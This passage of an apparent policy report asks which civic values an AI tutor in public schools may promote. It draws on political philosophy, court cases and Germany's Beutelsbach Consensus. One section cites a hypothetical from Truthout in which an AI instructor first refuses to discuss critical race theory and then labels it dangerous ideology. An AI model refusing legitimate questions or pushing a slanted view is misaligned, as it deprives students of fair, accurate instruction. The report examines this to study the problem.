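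Gutmann argues that nonrepression requires schools to teach truthfulness, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect, because people cannot deliberate if they lie to, attack or silence one another. The principle therefore counts against a neutral tutor, although it might seem to support one. Schools should teach these virtues "both by example and by argument" and teach students to think critically about them. A tutor on Gutmann's model could argue that opponents deserve the right to hold rallies. But if a student replied that some groups are too dangerous, the tutor would have to take the reply seriously and help the student develop it.

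Her example of a good lesson is a class at a Brooklyn high school on whether the United States was right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The teacher asked rapid questions such as "How do you know?", and most of the students tried out several positions. She hopes such lessons will make students more willing and able to argue about politics respectfully, even if they end up knowing no more facts.

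In *Creating Citizens* (1997), Callan starts from a problem that liberal states face. Their ideals of freedom and toleration require them to leave room for many ways of life, including some that threaten those ideals. But the ideals will last only if each generation holds them, so schools have to teach allegiance to them, which will limit diversity to some extent.

In *Callan's Citizens* (2000), a review of the book, O'Leary describes the virtues Callan has in mind. The main one is acceptance of what the philosopher John Rawls called the "burdens of judgement", which means recognising that people can reason freely and competently and still reach different conclusions. A person who accepts this doesn't assume that everyone who disagrees with her about abortion is ignorant or closed-minded, so she is readier to offer fair terms and keep to them. Callan adds an unsentimental patriotism because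 he fears that a sense of justice alone may be too weak when groups within a society clash.

O'Leary points out that patriotism, unlike justice, can be misused, and he doubts that attachment to a large modern state can compete with attachments closer to home. A school would therefore find it harder to justify a tutor that promoted patriotism than one that promoted tolerance.

Accepting the burdens of judgement also goes further than tolerance as defined above. A person can think her opponents are fools and still defend their right to speak. *Against Civic Schooling* (Murphy, 2013) reports that liberal theorists disagree about whether such tolerance is enough. Some hold that toleration and respect for democratic procedure depend on deeper moral virtues, such as autonomy and respect for moral diversity. Others hold that someone can be a very good citizen without these virtues. Unless good evidence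 shows that the deeper virtues are necessary, a public school has reason to start with the narrower commitments, which are less demanding for families who do not share a liberal outlook.

### The public-reason argument and Tillson's dilemma

Rawls asked how people with very different religions and philosophies could share a just and stable society. He answered that they should justify the use of political power, at least on basic questions, with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Matthew Clayton and David Stevens apply this idea to schools. Tillson sets out their argument and then criticizes it in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023).

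Taxpayers fund state schools and laws govern them, so deciding what these schools teach is an exercise of political power. Clayton and Stevens hold that such decisions must be acceptable to reasonable people, meaning people who treat others as free and equal and see society as a fair system of cooperation. On their view, schools may promote freedom, equality, fair cooperation and whatever these values require, because reasonable people by definition already accept them. Schools may not teach that a particular religion is false or that the best life is an independent one. Stephen Macedo, who also follows Rawls, described the motive behind this approach as "the desire to respect reasonable people" (quoted in Ebels-Duggan).

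The argument suits an AI tutor well because the principle that allows it to promote tolerance also forbids it to promote a party. But the argument works only if people can keep their political values separate from their other beliefs, and Callan thinks they often cannot. If someone is sure that every argument for abortion rights comes from ill will, she cannot in good conscience seek fair terms with the people who make those arguments. To accept the burdens of judgement as a citizen, she would have to change her moral outlook too. Callan concludes that Rawls's political liberalism is really a broader moral doctrine, which some citizens will reject.

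Clayton can allow schools to take a stand on a disputed factual claim if it affects how citizens treat one another, as claims about vaccine safety do. Tillson objects that officials must then judge whether a false belief would lead people to neglect their duties, which requires deciding that the belief is false. Tillson imagines a Substance Z that may or may not make medical treatment more effective. If reasonable citizens disagree about whether Z works, officials must take a view on that question before they can tell whether doubting Z does any harm.

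This creates a dilemma. If officials take a view, they rely on a judgement that some reasonable citizens reject, which the theory forbids. If they don't, schools must treat the dispute impartially, as they must any conspiracy theory that reasonable people believe. Tillson would drop the requirement that school policy be acceptable to all reasonable people, and have schools encourage as much confidence in a claim as the evidence supports.

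The dilemma is more serious for a civics tutor when it teaches facts than when it teaches norms. Anyone who counts as reasonable in this theory already wants fair terms of cooperation, so the tutor has good grounds to teach that losers of fair elections should concede. But applying that norm to a particular election requires someone to judge first whether the election was fair.

A defender of public reason could reply that reasonable citizens accept shared procedures for settling facts, even when they dislike the outcome. Recounts and court hearings are such procedures, and a tutor that relies on them is not imposing its makers' private opinion. This reply is fairly convincing for election fraud but less so for science, because Clayton and Stevens themselves concede that most scientific findings are not accepted by all reasonable people.

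### What parents can object to

In 1983 Vicki Frost, a mother in Hawkins County, Tennessee, found a story involving telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. Frost, a born-again Christian, spent more than 200 hours studying the series and sorted her religious objections to it into 17 categories, including evolution, pacifism and magic. Some schools let children use other books until the school board ended the arrangement. Schools then briefly suspended several children who refused to read the series, and seven families sued. A district judge ordered the schools to excuse the children from reading class and awarded the parents $51,531.

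An appeals court reversed the decision in August 1987. In *Mozert v. Hawkins* (1987), Chief Judge Lively reasoned that the schools had exposed the children to ideas but had not compelled them to affirm or deny any belief. Frost had testified that her family could not accept other religious views "on an equal basis with ours". Lively replied that public schools teach "a civil tolerance, not a religious one", which asks people to live and let live but not to regard all religions as equal. He said the case would have been different if the schools had made children say that all religions are roads to God. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal (Education Week, 1988).

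Lively's distinction is the best reply to parents who fear that lessons in tolerance will weaken their children's faith. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum is less conciliatory. *A Quick Introduction to "Deliberative Democracy" and Democratic Education* (Hauptli, 2023) quotes her as calling the mother's position "just not reasonable from the point of view of citizenship", because the children will live among people of many religions. But neither reply fully answers Frost's complaint about repetition. She could accept an occasional reference to ideas she opposed, but not a series of them, and repeated exposure may well change a child's beliefs without any compulsion.

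The Supreme Court has since given religious parents more protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025), Mahmoud v. Taylor began when Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with LGBTQ characters to elementary English classes and later stopped letting parents opt out. In June 2025 the Court ruled 6–3 that the county had to allow opt-outs because the lessons substantially interfered with the children's religious development. It considered the children's age and whether the lessons pressured them to conform. The dissenting justices argued that exposure to ideas alone is not coercion, and warned that parents might also challenge lessons on subjects such as patriotism or women's rights.

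After Mahmoud, a public school cannot safely assume that exposure without compulsion is lawful. A tutor with a promotion policy faces a further problem because its makers want it to persuade. The Maryland board had given teachers suggested replies to children's remarks, including "That comment is hurtful" for a child who said that someone born a girl can't be a boy. A system prompt can contain the same kind of script, and a tutor is likely to follow it more consistently than teachers would. One Hawkins County teacher, for example, testified that she looked at the lesson plans in the teachers' edition but "does her own thing".

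A school can reduce the conflict by having its tutor teach only civil tolerance, showing parents the tutor's instructions and offering another lesson to families with religious objections. But it cannot satisfy everyone. Frost testified that some subjects, including evolution and feminism, would offend her beliefs however they were presented. Gutmann's principle of nonrepression also bars parents from using schooling to keep their children from considering other ways of life.

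### Hidden agendas and official civics

Other critics would accept lessons in civil tolerance but suspect that "democratic values" means something more partisan. In *CIVIC*, a framework for using AI in social studies, Heafner and Maxwell (2025) want teachers to steer AI towards "democratic values, critical inquiry, and inclusive historical representation", and recommend "justice-oriented" approaches to technology. They are open about these aims, but a conservative parent who supports free speech and honest elections may disagree with them about what justice requires, and could fairly object if a school presented all of these aims as democracy.

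*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) provides an example that does not fit neatly on the left or right. Ceresa and Ceresa measured how far the internal activity of three older AI models leaned towards various ideas by default. One model scored 0.707 for honesty but –0.047 for civic role (seeing people as members of a community with public responsibilities). Its dominant frame was independence. Ceresa and Ceresa regard this as a failure to represent what democracy requires and want developers to correct it, but a libertarian might regard it as a healthy respect for the individual. Both views are compatible with democracy, so a tutor that promoted either would need further justification.

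Publishing the exact commitments instead of the general phrase addresses the worry about hidden agendas. The list can include "Opponents have the same right to hold rallies as you do," because people of any party can accept it, but not "Schools should expand their diversity programs," because people committed to democracy disagree about it. Bias is still possible with a published list. A school that taught acceptance of defeat only after a particular party had lost would be using a fair norm in a partisan way, so it should teach the norm every year.

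Critics on the left have the opposite worry, that official civics protects whoever is already in power. Sachs-Cobbe (2023) discusses two versions of this worry. One is that teaching the virtues of citizenship encourages students to leave society as it is, and the other is that it gives them the message that each citizen is mainly responsible for her own fate. These critics tend to call such teaching conservative, and if they are right, it may also be partisan.

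A government that controls the curriculum has an obvious interest in lessons about obeying the law and accepting election results, and less interest in lessons about how to remove it. But all five commitments also restrict the people in power. The rule of law binds officials, tolerance protects their critics, and a president who loses a fair election has to leave. Gutmann also challenges the status quo. She argues that citizens must not reproduce repressive or discriminatory practices, and that democratic education will fall short of its aims until Americans share in decisions at work as well as in government.

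This reply works only if the tutor teaches both halves of each commitment. When it explains why losers should concede, it should also explain what would make an election unfair, and how candidates and voters can challenge one through recounts, lawsuits, journalism and protest.

### Who may choose the commitments for a company's tutor

Voters can replace an elected school board that adopts a civics textbook, and parents can read the book, but the public usually can't replace a company that writes a tutor's system prompt or read the prompt. Gutmann wants parents, professionals and public officials to share authority over education, and she rejects exclusive claims to it by any of them or by "self-appointed vanguards" who avoid public accountability. In a passage that Hauptli quotes from her book *Democratic Education*, she argues that enforcing any moral ideal of education, liberal or conservative,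 without citizens' consent "subverts democracy". By this standard, a company has no right to impose even excellent values on a public school's students.

Gutmann does not object to private operation as such. She notes that a government could hire a private police force but would still be responsible for public safety. Similarly, a school district can buy a tutor from a company, but it remains responsible for what the tutor promotes.

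Critics on the right and left both fear that someone else will make the choice. *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, an article in the conservative Claremont Institute's *The American Mind*, warns that the left could control the values in AI tutors. It argues that most models already lean left and that even a balanced model can change with an update. Parents cannot inspect a model as easily as they can look through a textbook. The article adds that a government could impose political directives on a handful of models more easily than on every teacher.

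Truthout's *Educational AI Risks Becoming an Authoritarian Vehicle for Thought Control* (2025) describes a hypothetical student in 2030 who asks an AI instructor about critical race theory, an academic approach to racism and law. The instructor first refuses to discuss it, then calls it a dangerous Marxist ideology. The writer, a researcher at California State University, argues that totalitarian governments used to need vast numbers of people to control what students learned, but a few engineers could now do it with an update. The article cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for the federal government to buy AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The writer fears that officials will decide which ideas count as truth and which as social engineering.

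Both articles warn about the future, and neither shows that a school's tutor has indoctrinated anyone. They blame opposite sides, but both warn about concentrated power, which is a reason to prefer a neutral tutor. The risk is greater under a promotion policy, because whoever controls a tutor meant to change some attitudes can readily use it to change others.

The American Mind proposes three remedies: putting the same questions to every widely used model each year and publishing the results, letting families choose among tools with different values, and giving parents access to their children's chats. Choice would prevent any one company from setting the values for everyone, but it could also leave students with few commitments in common. A family that distrusts its opponents could choose a tutor that reinforces that distrust. Gutmann similarly objects to handing schooling over to religious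 and ethnic groups because she thinks this tends to prolong hostility between them. Access to chats would help parents catch a biased tutor, but some students would then avoid asking about views their parents dislike.

Truthout trusts human teachers, who can refuse an unjust order. A teacher can correct an AI tutor during class, but not when a student is using it alone at home.

One reasonable way to divide authority would be to let an elected body publicly choose a short list of exactly worded norms. Teachers and subject specialists would decide how to teach the norms and which factual claims the evidence supports. Parents could read the tutor's instructions and object to them. The company would build what the school asked for without adding its own commitments. Nobody would have authority to promote a party. Nonrepression would limit the elected body as well, so a legislature could not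 rightly order a tutor to hide critical race theory, or the criticisms of it, from students.

This arrangement would be hard to carry out in full, because a district can't control the commitments a model acquired in training, and a small district has little power to make a large company change its product. But a district can refuse to buy a tutor if the company won't disclose the tutor's instructions.

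The authority a tutor's makers need also depends on whether students have to use it. CivicsMind is free to anyone who visits the website, and the Institute for Humane Studies needs no more permission to offer it than a publisher does to sell a book about the Constitution. If a public school required students to use it, the institute's choice of commitments would become school policy, and the school board would have to answer for it to parents and voters.

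## How to decide which questions a tutor may treat as settled

CivicsMind answers yes when a user asks whether the First Amendment protects hateful speech, but gives no verdict when a user asks which party is right about guns. Philosophers of education call the first approach directive teaching and the second nondirective teaching. Michael Hand, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, distinguishes them by the teacher's intention. A teacher who teaches a claim directively intends to persuade students that it is true or false, while one who teaches it nondirectively intends not to persuade them and wants them only to understand the claim and the arguments about it.

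Directive and nondirective teaching differ in their aims, so either can use lectures or discussion. In his 2023 article on public schooling, Tillson notes that a directive teacher may let students work their own way to the answer, while a nondirective teacher may lecture on several rival theories without steering students toward one. A tutor that only asks questions is still teaching directively if it keeps asking until the student agrees with it. Disclosing a view isn't necessarily directive either, because a teacher who says "I voted for the school bond" may not be trying to persuade students.

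Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, doubts that intentions alone determine whether teaching is directive. Two teachers could behave identically in class, and on Hand's definition one might be at fault because of a private wish to persuade. Tillson would also look at what teachers do, such as nodding at one student's remark and challenging another's, or saying "we believe" where "I believe" would be accurate. His version suits a chatbot better, because nobody can be sure what a chatbot intends, or whether it intends anything. If a tutor replies "Great point!" to arguments for a wealth tax and "Have you considered the other side?" to arguments against one, it is teaching directively, even if its makers told it to be neutral.

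### Three tests

The simplest test for choosing between the two approaches is the behavioural criterion, which treats a question as open if a number of people disagree about the answer. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, attributes the criterion to Charles Bailey, who wrote in 1971 that controversy is a "social fact" and can arise in any area of knowledge. The test may appeal to public schools because a teacher can apply it by looking at a poll and never has to rule that some families are wrong.

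But some people deny that the Holocaust happened, so Bailey's test would permit a 2014 California assignment that asked eighth graders to consider whether it was real or a hoax invented for political and financial gain. The philosopher Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that children disagree about spellings and capital cities, which have known answers. He also objected that treating every dispute as open encourages the idea that truth is whatever a group takes it to be. Hand sharpened the second objection in a 2008 article, arguing that if teachers stay neutral wherever people disagree, students will conclude that agreement, not evidence, justifies a belief. The test also gives politicians a bad incentive, since they can reopen a settled question just by persuading enough followers to deny the answer.

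Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion instead, under which a question is open only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. The number of people on each side is irrelevant. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) sets out Hand's defence of this test, which starts from the claim that education should above all make students able and inclined to think and act rationally. Teachers serve that aim by showing students the evidence for a claim, helping them weigh it, and encouraging them to accept the claim only if the evidence is good enough. Hand applies the test to moral claims as well as factual ones, so a teacher may teach that a moral principle is correct if the arguments for it are decisive, but not if reasonable people can reject it.

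Under the political criterion, teachers should treat a moral question as settled if the public values of a liberal democracy entail an answer, and as open otherwise. Its supporters reason that a liberal state enforces some principles, such as equality before the law, and leaves others to each person's conscience, so teachers in state schools should endorse the principles that the state may enforce and take no position on the rest. The criterion resembles Clayton and Stevens's public-reason argument. It would let a tutor teach racial equality as settled, but not the morality of eating meat.

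Hand replies that a teacher who recommends a moral view is giving advice, not enforcing a command, so the limits on what a state may enforce don't determine what a teacher may recommend. He also thinks it "scarcely philosophically respectable" to promote whatever moral outlook a society happens to favour. Anders and Shudak illustrate the danger with divorce. On their reading, teachers following the political criterion would have condemned divorce when Americans widely saw it as a threat to the family, debated it when Americans disagreed about it, and approved it once most Americans accepted it.

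The divorce example counts against a test based on current opinion. It is a weaker objection to the philosopher John Petrovic's version, which relies on liberal principles such as freedom and equality, because those principles supported a right to divorce even when most people disapproved of it. Hand's point about advice is stronger, but a public school has to consider more than whether a view is correct. If a parent asks why the school's tutor teaches equal rights as settled, the school can point to the Constitution. It has no comparable answer if the tutor endorses a moral view only because the tutor's makers found the philosophical arguments decisive.

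### Questions that move between open and settled

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied political discussion in American high schools, proposed a fourth test. They would teach an issue as open if it is politically authentic, meaning that it has traction in public life and appears on ballots or in courts, party platforms, legislatures or political movements. Their example is a teacher in a state about to vote on banning same-sex marriage. Telling students that the question has one right answer would not prepare them for the campaign around them. Hess and McAvoy also worry that the epistemic criterion demands a much higher standard of argument than public debate ever meets, so teachers would have to leave out important issues.

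In his 2023 article, Tillson argues that a teacher can hold a discussion on a settled question, let students defend whatever they believe, and still hope that they eventually reach the right answer. But students may feel cheated when they find out that the teacher had an answer in mind. Sowey and Lockrobin, who both run philosophy discussions with children, warn in *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* that once students expect that a teacher already has the answer, they stop trusting that any discussion is really open. A tutor can reduce this risk by telling the student at the start whether it thinks the question has a known answer.

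Questions can also change status. Whether women should vote was a live political issue in the United States until 1920, and no school would now present it as an open question. Hess calls a question "tipping" while it is changing status. Same-sex marriage was tipping when she and McAvoy did their research, and several teachers they studied already wanted to teach it as closed because they equated opposition to it with racism. Bertucio observes that opponents of same-sex marriage would see closing the question as another attack in a continuing fight.

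The tests can give very different dates for these changes. In 1850 slavery was on ballots, in courts and in Congress, so Hess and McAvoy's test would have made it an open question, as would Bailey's. The epistemic criterion has trouble with this case as well. The arguments for slavery were already bad in 1850, but Dearden defined reason as the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed by a given time. That definition suits his own example, the far side of the moon, about which people could reasonably disagree until someone photographed it. Bertucio points out that it works badly for morals, because it doesn't let us say that a whole society reasoned poorly. A defender of the epistemic criterion who wants to call the slaveholders' arguments unreasonable in 1850 needs a standard of reason that does not depend on what most people accepted.

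### Who can judge what is contrary to reason

Bertucio likes the epistemic criterion in theory but thinks nobody can currently apply it to moral questions. He follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that modern moral debates never end because each side starts from premises the other rejects, and they share no standard for choosing between them. If so, a school that declares a moral question closed is only reporting its own preference. The epistemic test then becomes the behavioural one, because the majority of educators, or the loudest, decide what counts as controversial. Dearden admitted that "serious and mature people can be in disagreement precisely over what is controversial", and he offered no solution.

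Hand argued in 2008 that conscientious people reach rational agreement on important questions in most areas, including some about which moral reasons are good. Bertucio replies with the counterexamples of abortion, euthanasia and torture. Both are right about some cases. People who disagree about abortion often disagree about what counts as a good reason, but very few of them would defend ballot stuffing. Hand still defends the test. In *Revisited* (2026), he surveys the objections to his article and argues that one of them, which he calls the "value worry", fails.

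Even if the epistemic criterion is sound, teachers may apply it badly. Sowey and Lockrobin expect teachers to often mistake open moral questions for settled ones, partly because of bias and partly because few know the philosophical arguments well. A teacher who makes this mistake and then teaches directively risks indoctrinating the class. Teachers also disagree about what makes an issue controversial, as Kjøstvedt and Jøsok found in *Controversial issues in Norwegian social science classrooms*. If a school wrote down its judgements for an AI tutor, they would be applied more consistently, and parents could check the list. But a mistake on the list would affect every student who asked that question.

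One way to limit bias is to rely on experts. Anders and Shudak would also require that experts in the field disagree before a teacher treats a question as open. A book reviewed in Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* similarly recommends that teachers teach respect for experts' judgement where the public is divided but experts largely agree, as on evolution and global warming. It treats a question as open where both groups are divided. This rule is workable for questions of fact but helps less with norms. Political scientists can measure what happens to countries where losing candidates refuse to leave office, but their training gives them no special authority over what a citizen ought to value.

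### Alternatives to a simple choice

Tillson supports a version of the epistemic criterion but rejects both of Hand's main arguments for it. One is that students who see a teacher stay neutral on a well-supported claim will stop treating evidence as decisive. Warnick and Smith answered in 2014 that a teacher can set a maths problem without giving the solution, and students understand that they have to find it. Hand's other argument is that nobody can persuade students of an unproven claim without using irrational methods. Tillson objects that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making disbelief unreasonable, and that a teacher can persuade students by presenting such evidence honestly.

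Tillson's test instead depends on whether a proposition is momentous, meaning that being wrong about it, or having no view, is likely to make a large difference to how someone lives or acts. He imagines that only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns it from his doctor after his diagnosis and protests that nobody told him. The doctor replies, "You never asked." The doctor has clearly done wrong, and Tillson concludes that people who know a momentous truth have a duty to volunteer it. Teachers should therefore apply the epistemic criterion strictly to momentous propositions. They can apply it less strictly to low-stakes ones and use those for practice in reasoning.

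A civics tutor could follow the same division. Scholars now generally credit Madison with Federalist No. 55, though Alexander Hamilton also had a claim to it. Little harm would follow if a student spent a lesson arguing for Hamilton and left unconvinced that Madison wrote it. False beliefs about election fraud are momentous because a student who wrongly thinks an election was stolen may later refuse to recognise a lawful winner. Some of the people who attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021 acted on such a belief.

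Warnick and Smith prefer what they call soft-directive teaching, in which the teacher openly endorses a position, gives the reasons, and adds that students "should also think carefully about why we might be wrong". They would use this approach for both settled and unsettled questions. It is more candid than steering students towards an answer, and it gives them practice in disagreeing with an authority. Tillson objects that it gives students no way to tell strong claims from weak ones. A teacher who used the same tone for "dinosaurs existed" and "an asteroid killed the dinosaurs" would suggest that the two were equally certain. A tutor would make the same mistake if it endorsed an election result and a position on the minimum wage in identical words. If the tutor belonged to a company, the "we" in "why we might be wrong" would also mean the company, which should not recommend a minimum wage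 to public school students.

Warnick and Smith also raise a dilemma about any endorsement. If the evidence is convincing, the teacher's endorsement is unnecessary, and if it isn't, students will believe the claim because a teacher said so. Tillson replies that everyone has to take most things on authority. He believes that Everest is higher than K2 because he read it in a reliable encyclopaedia, and he can reasonably pass that belief on without having measured either mountain. Teachers inherit their authority from better-informed sources, and so do chatbots. A chatbot that cannot show where a claim came from gives the student little reason to trust it.

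Gregory (2014), in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that teachers should insist that students give reasons, test evidence and answer objections, but should not try to steer them to a particular conclusion. He applies this even to the choice between rival ways of framing an issue. Legal scholars, political theorists and ethicists disagree about how to frame same-sex marriage, for example, so he thinks students should inquire into that dispute as well.

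Tillson thinks this asks too much of students in technical subjects. If a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the class has probably not understood it. Claims about elections are often easier to check than claims about physics. A 16-year-old can read a recount report or a judge's opinion with some help, so a tutor could reasonably begin as Gregory suggests, by asking what evidence would show that fraud had changed a result and then looking for it. But if the student still reached a false conclusion, Gregory's approach would give the tutor no reason to do more than point out faults in the reasoning. On a momentous question, Tillson would have the tutor say that the conclusion is wrong.

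### Six statements

The table applies four of the tests to six statements that American students might bring to a tutor. "Open" means the tutor should teach the statement nondirectively.

| Statement | Behavioural: do people disagree? | Epistemic: can reasonable people disagree? | Political: do public values entail an answer? | Hess and McAvoy: is it live in politics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2020 US presidential result was changed by fraud" | Open | Settled: false | No answer, because it is a factual claim | Open |
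| "Russia altered vote tallies in 2016" | Open | Settled: no good evidence for it | No answer, because it is a factual claim | Barely live |
| "Losers of fair elections should concede" | Settled in principle: true | Settled: true, if "concede" means accepting the result | Settled: true | Settled: few campaign against it |
| "Voter ID laws are racist" | Open | Open as a general claim | Open | Open |
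| "Everyone has a duty to vote" | Open | Open | Open | Barely live in the US |
| "Hateful speech should be legal" | Open | Open | Depends on the country | Open |

The first two statements appeal to supporters of different parties, and each is easy to confuse with something true. A few people voted illegally in 2020. But judges rejected dozens of lawsuits over the election, and Georgia, which Joe Biden won by about 12,000 votes, recounted its presidential ballots by hand and confirmed that he had won. In 2016, Russia stole and leaked Democratic emails and probed state election systems. But the Senate Intelligence Committee's bipartisan investigation found no evidence that anyone had changed a vote.

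Under the behavioural criterion, both claims are open because many people have believed them. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel tested the criteria on conspiracy theories and concluded that the behavioural and political ones fail. He considers the epistemic criterion necessary but not sufficient, because conspiracy theories also raise social and personal difficulties that evidence alone doesn't resolve. He thinks teachers should also work on students' intellectual character.

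The claim about the 2020 election led to lawsuits, legislative hearings and election campaigns, while the claim that Russia changed votes never had a comparable movement behind it. A tutor that applied Hess and McAvoy's test to facts would therefore stage a debate on the false claim popular with Republicans and correct the one popular with Democrats, and both parties would have grounds to object. The test makes more sense for choosing which policy disputes deserve a student's time.

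All four tests support the statement about conceding, for different reasons. Hardly anyone rejects it openly, since candidates who refuse to concede nearly always say the election was unfair. It follows from the public values of a democracy because elections cannot transfer power if losers may ignore them. The argument for it also seems decisive, since a candidate who would have expected the other side to accept defeat can't reasonably refuse to do the same. But "concede" can also mean making a gracious speech or telephoning the winner, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a losing candidate has to do either.

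"Voter ID laws are racist" combines claims about what legislators intended, whether the laws reduce voting among minorities, and whether an unequal effect is enough to justify the word "racist". The evidence on intent varies from law to law. In 2008 the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's ID law. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down a North Carolina law that included an ID requirement, finding that its provisions targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". A tutor can teach what the courts decided about each law without treating the general statement as settled.

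The political criterion gives a less certain result on the duty to vote than the table suggests. A democracy needs many people to vote, so someone could argue that democratic values entail a duty to do so. But a democracy can survive if some people stay home, and freedom arguably includes the freedom to abstain. The philosophical arguments are also unsettled, since some philosophers think badly informed citizens do better not to vote. The tutor should therefore not tell students that they have a duty to vote, even though many civics teachers believe they do.

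The political criterion is ambiguous in cases like hateful speech. American law protects most hateful speech, while German law punishes incitement to hatred, and both countries are liberal democracies. If "public values" means the values that all liberal democracies share, they don't settle whether hateful speech should be legal. If it means the values in a particular country's constitution, an American tutor would teach that hateful speech should be legal and a German tutor would teach that it shouldn't. The first reading is better for a tutor, because the second treats the existence of a law as a reason to support it.

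A school could combine these tests. It could use the epistemic criterion for facts, and teach a norm as settled only if it passes both the epistemic and the political criteria. The political criterion would keep the tutor's makers from adding their own moral views, and the epistemic criterion would keep them from treating a norm as correct merely because it is official. Hess and McAvoy's test could then help the school choose which open policy questions to discuss. The tutor would then correct the first two statements, teach the third as true, and leave the other three to the student.

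### What a tutor needs in order to apply the tests

A tutor would need recent polls and a threshold to apply the behavioural criterion. If 30% of adults believe a claim, the claim is open under a threshold of 20% and settled under one of 40%, and the criterion doesn't include a way to choose between them. To apply the political criterion, the tutor would need a list of public values and an account of what follows from them. The epistemic criterion is the most demanding because the tutor needs a reliable source for the state of the evidence.

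For a disputed election, that source would include certified results, recount reports, court rulings and official investigations. The tutor also has to know what each document establishes. Judges dismissed some of the 2020 lawsuits because the people suing had no legal right to bring the case, so those dismissals don't show that the evidence of fraud was weak. Tillson explains that agreement among experts adds more confidence when they have checked a result independently, as when a second person does the same sum and gets the same answer. Georgia's hand count provided this kind of check because the first count had used machines. A tutor should not rely only on statements from the government of the day, which may have won or lost the election. Open web search can lead a tutor to unreliable sites. Standley's *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator* counts gullibility among a teacher's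 intellectual vices and gives the example of relying on discredited websites.

Evidence and law also change, so the tutor's information needs a date. A candidate's claim of fraud may be open the morning after an election, when nobody has investigated it, and settled two months later, after recounts and court hearings. A tutor whose library ended in May 2022 would explain gun rights without the June 2022 Bruen decision, which changed how courts judge gun laws. A language model may also have no information about events after its training ended, and unless someone supplies newer sources, it can present an old answer as current.

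The tutor also needs to know where the student lives. In the United States, whether voters need photo identification depends on the state. "Everyone has a duty to vote" is a moral claim there, but Australia fines citizens who fail to vote without a good reason, so an Australian student who brings up the claim may be asking about the law. If the tutor doesn't know the student's location, it can ask or say which place its answer applies to.

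Finally, a tutor needs ways to express uncertainty, because evidence comes in more degrees than "open" and "settled" can describe. Tillson's rule is that confidence should match the evidence. If the evidence shows that a claim is as likely true as false, he says teachers should teach that. If nobody can say how likely it is, they should present the rival views without recommending belief, disbelief or even doubt, which he calls "floating" them. A tutor following this advice would distinguish "investigators looked for altered votes and found none" from "a hand count confirmed the winner", since the second is stronger evidence.

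A tutor can also tell students that people disagree about whether a question is settled. If a student objects to its answer on the 2020 election, the tutor can acknowledge that many Americans share the objection, explain why it treats the question as settled, and say what kind of evidence would reopen it.

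## How human teachers have handled the same problem

A teacher who has sorted questions into open and settled still has to decide whether to say what she thinks, how hard to press a student who rejects a democratic norm, and what to do when the whole class agrees. German teachers have a professional code for these situations, while England and many American states have written rules into law.

### Germany's Beutelsbach Consensus

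In the early 1970s, West Germany was divided between two political camps of nearly equal strength, and civics lessons became part of their dispute. New teaching guidelines in the state of Hesse caused such a bitter quarrel that educators feared each state would teach its governing party's version of civics. In autumn 1976, the civic education agency of Baden-Württemberg invited academics from both camps to a conference in Beutelsbach. The agency's director asked Hans-Georg Wehling, a member of his staff, to look for points of agreement. Wehling's report, reprinted in *Brauchen wir den Beutelsbacher Konsens?* (Widmaier and Zorn, 2016), lists three principles that he thought nobody had contradicted.

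The ban on overwhelming forbids teachers to push students into desired opinions by any means that keeps them from reaching their own judgement. Wehling classed such teaching as indoctrination rather than civic education. The requirement of controversy obliges teachers to present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. The last principle is that students should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it. In a lesson on the minimum wage, a student with a weekend job would work out what she stood to gain or lose from an increase, and then how she might campaign for or against one.

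Wehling also asked whether teachers should compensate for students' backgrounds by giving extra attention to views they would not hear at home. He thought a teacher's own opinions mattered fairly little, since students would hear opposing views anyway.

Nobody at Beutelsbach voted on Wehling's three principles. He called his list a subjective impression and warned that a friendly meeting without an audience might have hidden real differences. He believed that the participants could have written a shared curriculum, but they never tried. The principles became central to German civic education only from about the mid-1980s. Some educators now call them the field's "Basic Law", after the German constitution, though a critic in 1985 thought they contained only pedagogical truisms. Bürger & Staat's *50 Jahre Beutelsbacher Konsens* (2026), an anniversary issue of the Baden-Württemberg agency's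 magazine, attributes their success to a widespread need for a practical basis that both camps could use.

Many German educators deny that a ban on overwhelming students and a duty to present controversy amount to a neutrality policy. In August 2026 the federal civic education agency (bpb) and all 16 state agencies began an anniversary campaign with the hashtag #NichtNeutral ("not neutral"). *50 Jahre Beutelsbacher Konsens* (2026), a bpb press release, commits civic education to democracy, human rights and political participation, and adds that state civic education is strictly nonpartisan. That position is a promotion policy in this report's terms.

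Engartner and Kenner (2026), in *Parteilich für die Grundrechte*, defend this reading principle by principle. They argue that the ban on overwhelming obliges teachers to uphold human dignity, because students cannot judge freely in a room where racist abuse is normal. In their view, controversy in class presupposes dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the welfare state, all of which the constitution places beyond amendment, so people who reject these principles have no claim to equal consideration in lessons. They also argue that students who want to defend their own interests need to understand how authoritarian movements work.

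German law supports at least part of this. Hakuba (2026) explains in *Neutralität im Klassenzimmer* that German teachers must actively profess the free democratic order and the constitution's basic values, but may not press their party or religious views on students. *Haltung zeigen statt schweigen*, a motion by Social Democrats in the Bavarian parliament (Bayerischer Landtag), cites a clause of the state constitution that requires schools to educate children "in the spirit of democracy".

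Critics attack the consensus from both sides. Lösch recounts in *Neutralität und Grundrechte* that the right-wing party AfD read a duty of neutrality into it when it set up a website for reporting teachers in 2018. From the left, Horst (2026) recalls in *Rotlicht* that education policy in the 1970s treated left-wing arguments as propaganda and lessons in the foundations of the state as the teaching of values. If that is right, a rule that teachers should be neutral about everything except the constitution favours people who are content with the existing order.

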